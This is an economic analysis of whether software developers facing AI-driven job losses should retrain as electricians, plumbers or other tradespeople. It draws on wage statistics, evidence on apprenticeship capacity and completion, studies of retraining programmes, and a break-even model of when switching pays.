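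The same 2005 article projected that the construction industry would grow from 6.7 million jobs in 2002 to 7.7 million in 2012. After the housing crash, it had only about 5.6 million. The Bureau says it doesn't try to anticipate business cycles, which is reasonable for a ten-year projection, but construction's cycles are unusually severe.

### Is there a shortage?

Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, says the industry will need 456,000 new workers next year, according to Midstory. The head of one of the group's chapters describes the shortage around Columbus as almost at crisis level. The 456,000 figure is less striking given that the Bureau projects about 587,000 openings a year in construction and extraction occupations, most of which employers fill routinely, though the two counts may differ in what they include. The Bureau's projection can't show whether there is a shortage,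 because its method assumes that the supply of workers and the demand for them balance overall.

Employers who are badly short of workers normally raise pay faster than other employers, but official figures show little sign of this in construction. Average construction pay rose 21.6 percent between 2019 and 2024 but fell 0.9 percent after inflation, according to Construction Coverage's *Construction Jobs With the Fastest-Growing Wages*. With 2025 included, the rise since 2019 is about 24 percent, almost the same as the rise in median pay for the typical occupation.

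The trades that people recommend to programmers did worse than average in the most recent year. The May 2024 medians come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*.

| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $62,350 | $63,190 | 1.3% |
| Plumbers | $62,970 | $63,800 | 1.3% |
| Heating technicians | $59,810 | $61,010 | 2.0% |
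| Developers | $133,080 | $135,980 | 2.2% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | 3.0% |

Prices rose 2.4 percent over the same period, so pay in all three trades fell slightly in real terms. These one-year changes are as unreliable for electricians as for developers, since each year's estimate shares most of its survey responses with the previous year's. The figures could also miss a shortage. Employers may meet it with overtime, which the survey doesn't record. And apprentices count as part of the trade they are learning, so a surge of new apprentices would lower the median even if every qualified electrician got a rise.

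Even with those allowances, a severe national shortage of electricians seems unlikely, because their pay has barely kept up with prices. Severe shortages near large building projects are much more plausible.

### Training places

Interest in the trades has changed quickly. In 2022 young people applied for technical jobs at a rate 49 percent lower than in 2020, according to data from the recruiting site Handshake in NPR's *America needs carpenters and plumbers. Try telling that to Gen Z* (2023). By late 2025 enrolment in trade-focused two-year colleges was almost 20 percent higher than in 2020, according to Marketplace's *AI is pushing young people toward the trades* (2025). In November 2026 Hsu described apprenticeships as currently popular and attracting people of all backgrounds.

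Apprenticeship places haven't kept up with this interest everywhere. Programmes get many more applicants than they have places, and they tie admissions to the work they expect, according to Briefly's *The Real AI Talent War Is for Plumbers and Electricians*. Apprentices learn on paid jobs, so a programme can grow only if its contractors have enough work and enough qualified people to supervise. Nearly 1,000 people came to an apprenticeship event held by an electricians' union branch in central Ohio, according to America's Work Force Radio's *Dorsey Hager talks record apprenticeship outreach* (2026).

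David Long, head of the National Electrical Contractors Association, told a source cited by Briefly that the industry had kept pace with retirements by training new electricians, though the scale of data-centre projects was a challenge. His members would gain from more trainees, so he has little reason to understate a shortage, which makes his statement useful evidence against the more alarming claims.

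Around Sacramento, California, there are 423 openings a year for plumbers, but training programmes issue only 40 awards, all from one college, according to Centers of Excellence's *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters* (2025). The real gap may be smaller, because employers also hire experienced plumbers and people who learned on the job. Still, a region like this may have work for more plumbers but too few places to train them, which would make it hard for newcomers to enter the trade.

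Ohio had 22,676 active apprentices in April 2024, the third most of any state, according to Axios' *More Ohioans embracing skilled trades* (2024). About 19 percent, or roughly 4,300, were in electrical work. If they were spread evenly over a five-year course, the state would have room for fewer than 900 new electrical apprentices a year, before allowing for dropouts. People who completed any kind of apprenticeship there in early 2024 earned $31.98 an hour on average.

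Someone who can't get a place can start as a labourer or helper and apply again. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 137,000 openings a year for these jobs, with median pay of $46,680. Most are for general labourers, though. Electricians' helpers have only 6,100 openings a year and plumbers' helpers 4,400, and both occupations are growing more slowly than average.

### How much depends on data centres

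The Bureau expects data centres and the power plants and lines that supply them to create work for electricians. Forecasts from outside the government are bolder. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, models the labour that the AI build-out would need and finds that even conservative scenarios for AI adoption create sudden jumps in demand for workers. It also reports that the IBEW, the main American electricians' union, aims to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade for AI data centres, equal to about 12 percent of all electricians' jobs.

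The dependence is heaviest in a few places. Hager estimates that data centres provide about 40 percent of all building-trades hours in the Columbus area. If he is right, halving that work would cut total hours there by about a fifth unless other construction replaced it. Baukman and many other new apprentices are training in Columbus.

Other construction was weaker at the end of 2025. According to Plumbing & Mechanical, total construction starts were up by a mid-single-digit percentage on the year before, with data centres among the main sources of growth, but building of single-family houses had declined. Remodelling had become a larger share of housing work. That suits plumbers who do repairs, since urgent work such as fixing a burst pipe can't wait for interest rates to fall.

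By late 2026 several things threatened the data-centre boom:

- **Local opposition.** On 3 November voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).
- **Falling AI shares.** On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index stood about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending.
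- **Grid delays.** The International Energy Agency expects slow grid connections to limit growth, and planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

None of these would stop construction immediately. Five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October, much of it to data centres, according to The Next Web, and builders rarely abandon a half-finished site. A ballot measure may also only move a project to the next county, though that doesn't help an electrician with a mortgage in the county it left. Grid delays even create work for power-line workers, because utilities need them to build the missing connections.

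Timing is the greater problem for a career changer. An electrical apprentice who starts in 2027 will qualify at about the time the five-year boom that Blackstone's president forecast would end, so she would be on trainee pay during the boom and looking for qualified work after it. If building slows sooner, programmes that set admissions by expected work will probably cut their intake, which would affect applicants before most electricians.

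### What would happen if developers moved in

If 5 percent of American developers, about 86,000 people, retrained as electricians, their number would equal 10.5 percent of the country's electrician jobs. It would be 18 percent more than a year's openings, and more than the 75,900 jobs the Bureau expects the trade to add in a decade.

The effect on pay depends on the elasticity of labour demand, the percentage by which employers increase the number of workers they want when pay falls by one percent. A rough estimate is

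fall in pay = percentage rise in the number of workers ÷ elasticity of labour demand

The value for electricians is uncertain, so the table uses a low one and a high one. The second row divides the 86,000 among electricians, plumbers, heating technicians and welders in proportion to the size of each trade.

| Where the 86,000 go | Rise in workers | Fall in pay, elasticity 0.5 | Fall in pay, elasticity 2 |
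|---|---|---|---|
| All become electricians | 10.5% | 21% (median falls to about $50,000) | 5% (median falls to about $59,900) |
| Spread over four trades | 3.9% | 8% | 2% |

With the low elasticity, electricians would earn about as much as the typical American worker if the whole group made a switch that looked sensible for one developer. The formula is crude for changes as large as 21 percent and holds everything else fixed, and it probably overstates the fall in pay. Apprentices do less work than qualified electricians, so if each counted as half a worker, the fall would be half as large until they qualified. Some developers would also take training places that other people would have filled, which would add nobody to the trade. Spread over five years, the newcomers would number about 17,200 a year, a little under a quarter of openings. If data centres need another 100,000 electricians,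 they could absorb the whole group.

Limited training places make a sudden collapse in pay unlikely, since 86,000 developers couldn't all start at once. This protects current electricians, so crowding would first hurt applicants, who would wait longer or settle for a helper's job.

### If AI replaces many other office workers

Other workers would be looking for new jobs too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 752,100 between 2025 and 2035. If a tenth of that number of office workers moved to the same four trades, they would add almost as many workers as the 86,000 developers. Much more automation could raise or lower trade pay.

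The optimistic argument builds on economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that when some industries become much more productive, pay also rises in those that don't. Live musicians earn more than they did a century ago, although a string quartet still takes four people the same time to play. The argument is that if AI makes design, paperwork and planning cheaper, building projects will cost less and customers will order more of them. Because each project still needs someone to pull the cable, physical work would become the bottleneck and its price would rise.

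The pessimistic argument fits the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who treat production as a set of tasks done by either machines or people. When machines take over some tasks, the people who did them compete for the rest, which lowers pay there unless higher productivity or new tasks create enough extra demand for labor. Displaced office workers are also customers of the trades, so they may apply for apprenticeships while cutting back on work such as kitchen renovations.

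Both fit into the crowding formula if the rise in workers is subtracted from the rise in demand at current pay. With an elasticity of 1, if demand for trade work rose 10 percent and the number of workers rose 5 percent, pay would rise by about 5 percent. If demand fell 5 percent and the number of workers rose 10 percent, pay would fall by about 15 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that a modest change in customers' spending can decide whether pay rises or falls.

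Customers' spending depends partly on who receives the income that AI generates. If it goes mainly to a small number of shareholders, they may build houses and data centres, but they won't replace millions of ordinary kitchens. Demand could also fall well before the extra workers qualify, because office workers can lose their jobs within months and training an electrician takes years. So far, enrolment is rising and trade pay isn't growing faster than pay elsewhere, which doesn't support the idea that physical work is already a bottleneck. This evidence is weak, because AI hasn't yet displaced workers on a large scale. Both arguments would fail if robots could do the physical work.

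### Injuries and the length of a trade career

Trade work is more dangerous than software. The Bureau counted about 9.6 fatal injuries per 100,000 full-time construction workers in 2023, against 3.5 across all jobs. Heating technicians have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation, according to the Bureau, mainly from burns and from straining muscles on heavy equipment. Electricians risk shocks, burns and falls. Plumbers risk cuts from tools, burns from hot pipes and falls from ladders, and they are often on call at night and at weekends.

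Wear on the body is harder to measure than accidents, but it is probably one reason people leave the trades. If 7.7 percent of workers left every year, 45 of every 100 would still be in the occupation after ten years. At the developers' rate of 4.8 percent, 61 would. This is a simplification, since people who have trained for five years are probably less likely to leave than labourers in their first job.

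Someone who starts an apprenticeship at 35 and qualifies at 40 would face another 27 years of kneeling and climbing before 67, the age for a full Social Security pension. Many tradespeople move to less physical work before then. Building inspectors earned a median of $74,690 in May 2025, and construction managers earned $106,980 in May 2024. Managers typically need a bachelor's degree, which many former developers, unlike many electricians, already have. However, both jobs are more exposed to AI than the manual trades, so a developer who left software because of AI could face the same risk again at 55.

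## Whether retraining programmes work

Some retraining programmes raise earnings substantially, but ordinary short courses for job seekers have little detectable effect. The successful programmes usually prepare people for employers who are hiring, or build on what trainees already know. Most people in these studies earned far less than software developers, so their pay was much easier to raise. A trade apprenticeship pays a wage and ends in a qualification that other employers accept, but fewer than half of American apprentices finish within six years.

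### What losing a job costs

Retraining for a laid-off developer is best compared with the job she would otherwise find, which often pays less than her old one. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving workers who left struggling firms had lasting losses averaging 25 percent of their yearly earnings. The size of the loss depended more on the local job market and the worker's former industry than on age or sex. In *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, Moore and Scott-Clayton (2025) found a similar loss, 22 percent, for people in Ohio who lost jobs between 2002 and 2008. About a quarter of that loss came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well. A course can't restore this part, which could be large for someone who leaves a big technology company.

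A developer on median pay who lost 25 percent of their pay would still earn about $102,000, roughly 60 percent more than the median electrician. But losses vary widely around that average. In *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025), people who found work quickly lost nothing on average, while those who were out of work for a long time had large and lasting losses.

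In *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (2025), Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues studied West German firms that closed between 2000 and 2005. They found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses accounted for much of the average loss. Losses differed widely even among people from the same firm with the same education, age and gender. According to the researchers' working paper, the workers who lost least had quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region. The others eventually made about as many changes, but later.

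Finding work quickly may not have caused the better outcomes, because the people who found work fastest may also have been the ones employers most wanted. Still, these studies give a laid-off developer a reason to look for work before committing to a long unpaid course. Apprentices avoid part of this problem because they earn while they train.

### General programmes for job seekers

The main federal programmes for American job seekers ran under the Workforce Investment Act until Congress replaced it in 2014 with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). They offer basic help such as job listings, one-to-one advice from staff, and vouchers for training. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research company Mathematica and its partners tested them in a national experiment, randomly assigning more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to one of three groups. Each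 group had access to different services for the first 15 months. The table shows survey results after 30 months, from Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*.

| Services available | Enrolled in any training | Earnings compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help only | 34% | – |
| Basic help and staff advice | 41% | $7,100 more |
| Basic help, staff advice and training vouchers | 50% | $3,400 more (not statistically significant) |

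Access to staff advice raised earnings by 20 percent over 30 months according to survey data, and by 7 percent over 36 months according to government wage records. People with access spent an average of only 27 more minutes with staff than people without it. Adding access to vouchers didn't raise earnings any further.

Mathematica calls the training result inconclusive, because many people without vouchers paid for courses themselves or found other funding. Vouchers raised the share who trained by only 9 percentage points, so if training raised a trainee's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, the average for the whole group would rise by only $90, which is easy to miss. But two other findings are discouraging. Only 41 percent of the people in the voucher group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. And over the study period, training cost both trainees and taxpayers more than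 it returned, mainly because people earned less while they trained.

These courses were much shorter than an apprenticeship. The typical person who completed one took about five months.

Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, analysed 23 million records of participants in WIOA programmes between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5 percent received any training. Among people whose jobs before and after are known, 27 percent went back to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. The most common job after training was truck driving, at 16 percent. Apprentices did best on the researchers' index, which combines changes in pay with changes in how routine the work is, and older people did worse than younger ones. Jacobs and Canedy warn that people who choose training differ from those who don't, so these patterns don't show what training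 caused. Their index also measures exposure to routine work rather than to AI.

### Training for workers who lost jobs to imports

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 to pay for training and extend unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to imports. Two evaluations of it reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026) summarises the first, which Mathematica published in 2012. After four years, participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant.

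The economist Benjamin Hyman used 20 years of earnings records in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* and found a much more favourable result. Government investigators decided which groups of laid-off workers qualified, and some approved far more cases than others. The choice of investigator had little to do with the workers' prospects, so comparing cases handled by lenient and strict investigators comes close to a random trial. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, even though they gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better opportunities. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

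Hyman's estimate is preferable because his method is better at removing hidden differences between the groups and his longer follow-up leaves more time for training to raise pay. These points also suggest that judging a long course by pay in the first year or two afterwards tends to undervalue it.

But the programme helped few of the people it was meant for. It covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

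### Training tied to employers

Sector-based programmes train people for an industry in which local employers are hiring. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomised trials of programmes that screened applicants, trained them for jobs, coached them in workplace behaviour and gave them practical support. Earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent after training, and the gains lasted. One of the trials, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four providers in Tulsa, New York City and north-east Ohio (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019, *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation*).

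Most of the gain came from trainees getting better jobs in higher-paying industries, rather than from more people finding work. In an earlier version of the paper, Katz and colleagues attribute much of the gain to certified skills that trainees could take to another employer. Companies tend to provide too little of this training because a rival can hire a worker after they have paid to train her.

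Trade apprenticeships share several of these features, including employer involvement, selection of applicants and a portable qualification, which is a good reason to expect them to work better than a five-month course with a voucher. But the trials covered low-wage workers, who could move to better-paying industries. Few industries pay better than software, so changing industry would lower most developers' pay. The results also apply only to people who would pass the providers' screening.

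### Danish workers who had to change occupation

Denmark provides unusually good evidence on people who could no longer do their old job. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studies workers who were physically injured in accidents at work, using records that ran from 1995 to 2017, according to the American Economic Association. Such accidents are more or less random within an occupation, so the people who needed a new career were otherwise much like their colleagues.

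The researchers also used Danish admission rules to separate the effect of a degree from differences between people who take one and people who don't. A trained carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while a trained landscape gardener would first have to complete three more years of high school, according to *Changing Tracks* on the blog plausiblyexog (2023). Workers who got into higher education moved from disability benefits to full-time jobs and earned 25 percent more than before their injuries. *Changing Tracks* reports that similar workers without higher education ended up entirely on disability benefits. A follow-up by Humlum and Plato, *Reskilling and Resilience*, estimates that retraining prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers.

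These workers moved from physical work to office work, the opposite of the move people recommend to programmers. Their degrees also built on what they already knew, as when a carpenter learned to design buildings. An ordinary apprenticeship would use little of a developer's experience. A closer equivalent would be a job that combines physical and office work, such as programming the control systems of large buildings.

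### Workers in jobs exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people in about 108,000 periods of government-funded training with similar people who received only help with job search. The two people in each pair came from the same broad group of occupations, had similar exposure to AI, and left the programme in the same year.

Trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more a quarter than the workers they were matched with, or roughly 14 percent. Those who trained for jobs with high AI exposure gained less, about $1,040. In a revised version with data up to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the quarterly gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the rise mainly to people moving into jobs less exposed to AI.

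This is the most direct evidence for moving away from exposed work, but it is weaker than a randomised trial. Case workers helped decide who received training, and they may have chosen people with better prospects in ways the records don't show. The first version followed earnings for only three quarters after training. It also found the largest gains in years when employers were short of workers, so a trainee who qualifies in a weak job market may gain less.

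The people in the study had very different jobs and pay from software engineers. Many from the most exposed jobs had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks. Before training, participants earned an average of about $40,000 a year in 2010 prices, or a little under $60,000 today. That is less than half the median developer's pay, and an electrician's wage would be a rise for many of them.

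Computer and mathematical workers rank near the top of the study's index of how easily people retrain for AI-intensive work. This mostly shows that trainees from computing jobs moved into more AI-intensive jobs than the workers they were matched with. The index's formula converts even a fall in pay into a small positive number, so a high rank doesn't mean pay rose.

### How an American apprenticeship runs

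A registered apprenticeship follows an agreement that a federal or state agency has approved. Federal rules require a pay scale that rises with skill and recommend at least 144 hours of classes a year. Union electrical programmes usually last five years, with about 8,000 hours of paid work and 900 hours of classes, often in the evening.

Applicants for these programmes generally need a high school diploma and an algebra course. They take an algebra and reading test, which most developers should find easy, and then have an interview. The interview often determines an applicant's place on the waiting list, so a developer has to convince a panel of electricians and contractors that she will stay for five years.

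The table shows a typical sequence. The pay steps are invented and assume a qualified worker earns $34 an hour, about what the Virginia apprentice whom Fortune interviewed expected to earn.

| Year | Work on site | Classes | Share of qualified rate | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry materials, dig trenches, fix boxes and supports | Safety, tools, basic circuits | 50% | $17.00 |
| 2 | Bend metal pipe for cables, pull cable | Electrical code, reading plans | 60% | $20.40 |
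| 3 | Connect lighting and panels | Transformers and motors | 70% | $23.80 |
| 4 | Install motor controls, trace faults | Control systems, grounding | 80% | $27.20 |
| 5 | Run small jobs under light supervision | Preparation for the licence exam | 90% | $30.60 |

An apprentice usually starts with a probation period of up to a year, during which either side can end the agreement without giving a reason.

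### How many finish

Of the roughly 167,000 people who started a registered apprenticeship of any kind in 2017, 46.8 percent completed it within six years, according to Social Finance's *Reaching One Million Active Apprentices Starts with Retention*. In *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States*, 24.8 percent of construction apprentices had completed by the end of the study, 40.1 percent had cancelled and 35.0 percent were still registered, so the final completion rate for this group must be between 25 and 60 percent.

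Annual totals also suggest that many apprentices drop out. Independent Electrical Contractors' *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Growth Accelerates, but Construction Workforce Gap Persists* estimates that 38,000 to 43,000 people completed four-to-five-year construction programmes in the 2025 fiscal year, equal to 11 to 14 percent of active construction apprentices. If everyone finished in five years and enrolment were steady, the figure would be 20 percent. Growing enrolment explains part of the shortfall, because new apprentices are several years from finishing.

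Non-union construction apprentices had 77 percent higher odds of cancelling than union apprentices. Odds are the share who cancel divided by the share who don't, so this doesn't mean they were 77 percent more likely to cancel. If 35 percent of union apprentices cancelled, about 49 percent of non-union apprentices would have. Union programmes may choose applicants more carefully, so better training may not explain the whole gap. Black apprentices had 41 percent higher odds of cancelling than white apprentices, and women had 11 percent higher odds than men.

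Social Finance points out that the federal database doesn't record why apprentices leave. Low starting pay, long drives between sites, physical strain and evening classes are plausible reasons. Apprentices can also lose their place on a job when a contractor runs out of work. Some who cancel probably stay in the trade without finishing the programme. That is a better outcome than the statistics suggest, but it can leave them without a full licence.

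Australia has a similar problem. Of the apprentices and trainees who started there in 2019, 54.8 percent had completed after four years, according to official figures in *Nearly half of Australian apprentices fail to finish* (2026). The completion rate was 40 percent in the automotive trades and 27 percent in construction and mining labouring. The overall rate is not directly comparable with the American 46.8 percent because it includes traineeships, which are often shorter. But the way the United States runs its programmes is not the only cause of high dropout rates.

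### How to read a programme's claims

Providers often advertise the share of their graduates who have jobs, which leaves out everyone who dropped out. The Australian article reports that 96 percent of people who complete an apprenticeship find work. If that applied to the 2019 starters, 54.8 percent of whom finished, only about 53 percent of starters would have both finished and found work. Some of the others will have found work too, but without the qualification. Jacobs and Canedy's index has a similar weakness. It omits people with no recorded earnings after the programme, which they say almost certainly makes the results look better.

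Before-and-after pay figures can mislead because people often enrol just after their income has fallen, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Suppose an office worker who normally earns $60,000 loses her job, makes $30,000 that year and then takes a course. If she earns $50,000 afterwards, the provider can report a 67 percent rise, although she earns 17 percent less than in a normal year. She might also have found the $50,000 job without the course. In the WIOA records, more than three quarters of trainees had higher real pay afterwards, but before the programme they had earned only about half as much as people who didn't train.

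A provider can best show whether its programme works by reporting, for everyone who enrolled, the share who completed, the share now working in the trade, and their pay a few years later. It would also compare them with similar people who applied but didn't get a place, though few programmes can do this. The completion rate is easier to check, because the US Department of Labor's *Apprentice Completion Rate Analysis* gives national averages by state, industry and year from 2013 to 2024. In March 2026 the department also issued guidance for programmes and state agencies, *Registered Apprenticeship Program Completion Rates*. A programme with a completion rate well above its industry's average may train people better or select them more strictly. Either way, applicants also need to know how long its apprentices spend out of work between jobs.

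### Who pays in 2026

Employers pay most of the cost of a trade apprenticeship because they pay the apprentice's wages. In union programmes, contractors also usually pay into a joint training fund for every hour their employees work, so apprentices pay little or no tuition. Non-union programmes are more likely to charge fees, though some employers refund them.

Public help for individuals is small. According to Jacobs and Canedy, about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers at a total cost of about $500 million, or roughly $2,500 each. Under the version of the rules that Mathematica tested, people qualified as dislocated workers if they had been laid off and were unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry. A laid-off developer might meet that test, but someone who resigns to retrain generally wouldn't. Apprenticeships accounted for only 2 percent of WIOA training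 in 2023–24.

Most of the new federal money goes to states, employers and organisations that run programmes. JFF's *Reaching the Goal of One Million Apprenticeships* lists nearly $84 million in state apprenticeship grants, a $30 million training fund for industries that include the skilled trades, and up to $145 million that is paid according to results. The industries it names for the $145 million include shipbuilding, semiconductors and health care, but not construction. The US Department of Labor (2026) also has a $35.8 million fund for apprenticeships in manufacturing. These grants may create more apprenticeships, but they won't directly raise a first-year apprentice's pay.

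Wage insurance would help more than retraining with the drop in income. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid workers over 50 part of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000. Leibenluft describes a study in which Hyman and two other economists compared workers just above and just below the age limit. The insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years and total earnings by $18,000 over four years. It also brought the government more revenue than it cost.

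The whole programme lapsed in 2022, and only workers approved before then still receive help. It covered people who lost jobs to foreign trade, not to AI. For a developer who became an electrician at median pay, the $10,000 payment would have covered less than a seventh of one year's drop in salary.

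## Working out whether a developer should switch

A developer on median pay would gain by moving into a trade now only if her software career were to end within about three years and she couldn't retrain afterwards. If she could retrain later on the same terms, each extra year in software would leave her better off. The answer differs for people already shut out of software, and depends heavily on what a former developer could earn in other work.

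### The break-even calculation

The calculation compares total pay over the same number of years with and without a switch. It uses six values:

- S, a developer's yearly pay: $135,980, the median
- F, fallback pay, which is what she would earn if she lost her software job and never got another: $50,980, the median for all jobs
- W, the yearly pay of a qualified tradesperson: about $63,000
- a, average yearly pay during training: $44,000
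- k, the years of training: 5
- N, the number of years compared

If she stays and her software work lasts t more years, she earns S × t + F × (N − t). If she starts training now, she earns a × k + W × (N − k). Switching now pays more if t is less than

T = [a × k + W × (N − k) − F × N] ÷ (S − F)

Over ten years, a developer who switches earns $220,000 during training and $315,000 in five years of qualified work, a total of $535,000. That is only $25,200 more than the $509,800 they would earn from ten years of fallback pay. Developer pay is $85,000 a year more than fallback pay, so T is 25,200 ÷ 85,000, or 0.3 years. Over thirty years, the trade's lead over fallback pay grows to $265,600 and T rises to 3.1 years.

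The $44,000 is about 70 percent of the median electrician's pay, and 70 percent is the average of the five steps in the apprentice pay scale described earlier. It is also close to $42,640, and the lowest-paid tenth of electricians earn less than that, according to BLS.

The table repeats the calculation with the latest median for each trade. It uses the same training pay for every trade, which probably understates what apprentices earn in the two best-paid ones.

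| Trade | Median pay | T over 10 years | T over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator installers | $109,910 | 3.1 | 16.9 |
| Power-line workers | $95,320 | 2.2 | 12.6 |
| Plumbers | $63,800 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Electricians | $63,190 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Heating technicians | $61,010 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Welders | $51,000 | Never pays | Never pays |

Lower developer pay makes switching easier to justify. At the electrician's wage and over thirty years, T is 5.5 years for someone on the median programmer's pay of $100,390, and 8.6 years for a developer on $82,460, the cutoff for the lowest-paid tenth.

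A developer can't know how long she will keep working in software, but total pay rises in a straight line with t, so she can compare T with the average number of years she expects. For the median developer, an average of 3.2 years means about a 27 percent chance each year of leaving software for good. For the developer on $82,460, the chance is about 11 percent. Losing one job and finding another developer job doesn't count as leaving.

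### What former developers could earn instead

The result depends more on F, the fallback pay, than on which of the ordinary trades the developer chooses. T falls to zero when F equals the average yearly pay on the trade path, which is about $60,000 over thirty years, including the training years. A developer who could earn more than that in other work would lose money by switching now, even if her job ended tomorrow. The median computer support specialist, for example, earns $62,890, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

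Most evidence suggests that F is well above $50,980. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites a finding that workers with bachelor's degrees lose about 20 percent of their wages after displacement. After that loss, the median developer would earn about $108,800. Even if she were also out of work for one year in four, she would average $81,600 a year.

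The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after holding it for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent were working again, including 76.8 percent of those from the information industry. Of all displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. These figures include people who returned to their old occupation, so they overstate F for someone who can't get hired in software again.

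Few developers who change jobs seem to leave the field. In *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?*, Magrini used millions of American online profiles and found that half of the software engineers who changed jobs between 2023 and 2026 moved to another software engineering role, about the same share as in 2019–22. Moves into software management fell from 8 to 6 percent, and moves into founding a company rose from 2 to 3 percent. Online profiles are a poor way to find people who became plumbers, though, because plumbers have less reason to keep a profile up to date.

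Revelio Labs' *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025) covers all tech workers, not only developers, after the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. By mid-2023, more than 60 percent of those changing jobs were going to companies outside the tech industry, such as schools, banks and aerospace firms. Those who left the industry earned 12 percent more than before on average, compared with 18.6 percent more for those who stayed. These averages leave out anyone who hadn't found a job. Entry-level staff were the most likely to leave the industry. Individual cases can be much worse than the averages, as the title of Nickelsburg's report on laid-off tech workers in Seattle, *From coder to shuttle driver* (2026), shows.

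The next occupation matters as much as the speed of the move. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues studied Americans who changed occupation between 2018 and 2024. People leaving shrinking occupations with high AI exposure had 5.2 times higher odds of entering another shrinking occupation than a growing one. Only about 30 percent of moves from one shrinking occupation to another were to one that typically pays at least 5 percent more. That estimate is for workers with a high school diploma, so the trap may be weaker for college graduates.

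AI could also lower F by replacing many office workers. If fallback pay fell to $40,000, T over thirty years would rise to 6.2 years. The financial case for a trade is therefore strongest if AI reduces demand for most office work, not just software, while demand for manual work holds steady.

### Why waiting usually pays

The break-even formula assumes that a developer who loses her job is stuck on fallback pay. Suppose instead that she can start the same apprenticeship then, on the same terms. If she works in software for t more years first, her total pay is S × t + a × k + W × (N − t − k). Subtracting the total for switching now leaves

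gain from waiting = (S − W) × t

A developer on the median salary gains $72,790 for every year she stays in software instead of switching to the trade. A developer who earns $82,460 gains $19,270. There is a gain whenever software pays more than the trade, however soon the software job ends.

A waiting list makes little difference here. If she spends a year on fallback pay before a place comes up, she loses W − F, or $12,210. One extra year of median developer pay would cover almost six years of waiting.

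Moving early makes sense if the trades are likely enough to close to newcomers altogether. The next table shows how likely that would have to be, over thirty years, for a median developer who expects her software work to end after one, two or three years.

| Years of software work left | Chance of never getting a training place that justifies switching now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 3 | 93% |

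Crowding in the trades is a reason to switch early only if it would shut later entrants out, because lower pay would also hurt those who had already switched. There is also little sign that retirements have created a temporary opportunity to enter the trades, since 13.7 percent of tradespeople are 60 or over, compared with 13.4 percent of other workers, according to ZipRecruiter's *Unclogging the Pipeline*.

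Age also limits the option. An apprentice earns less than fallback pay for five years, then needs almost three years of qualified work to make up the difference. Retraining therefore stops paying off about eight years before retirement, or at 59 for someone who plans to retire at 67. Employers' preferences or knee problems may set an earlier limit.

### A graduate with no developer offer

A 22-year-old without an offer has no developer salary to give up. Becoming an electrician would bring her about $392,000 more over forty years than fallback pay. It is harder to decide whether she should first spend another year looking for a software job.

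Suppose she takes an ordinary job for a year while she applies for developer jobs, and will start an apprenticeship later if the search fails or the software job ends. The delay costs her $12,210. A developer job at $82,460 would pay $19,270 a year more than the trade. To justify the delay, she needs a 13 percent chance of getting a developer job if it would last five years, or a 32 percent chance if it would last only two.

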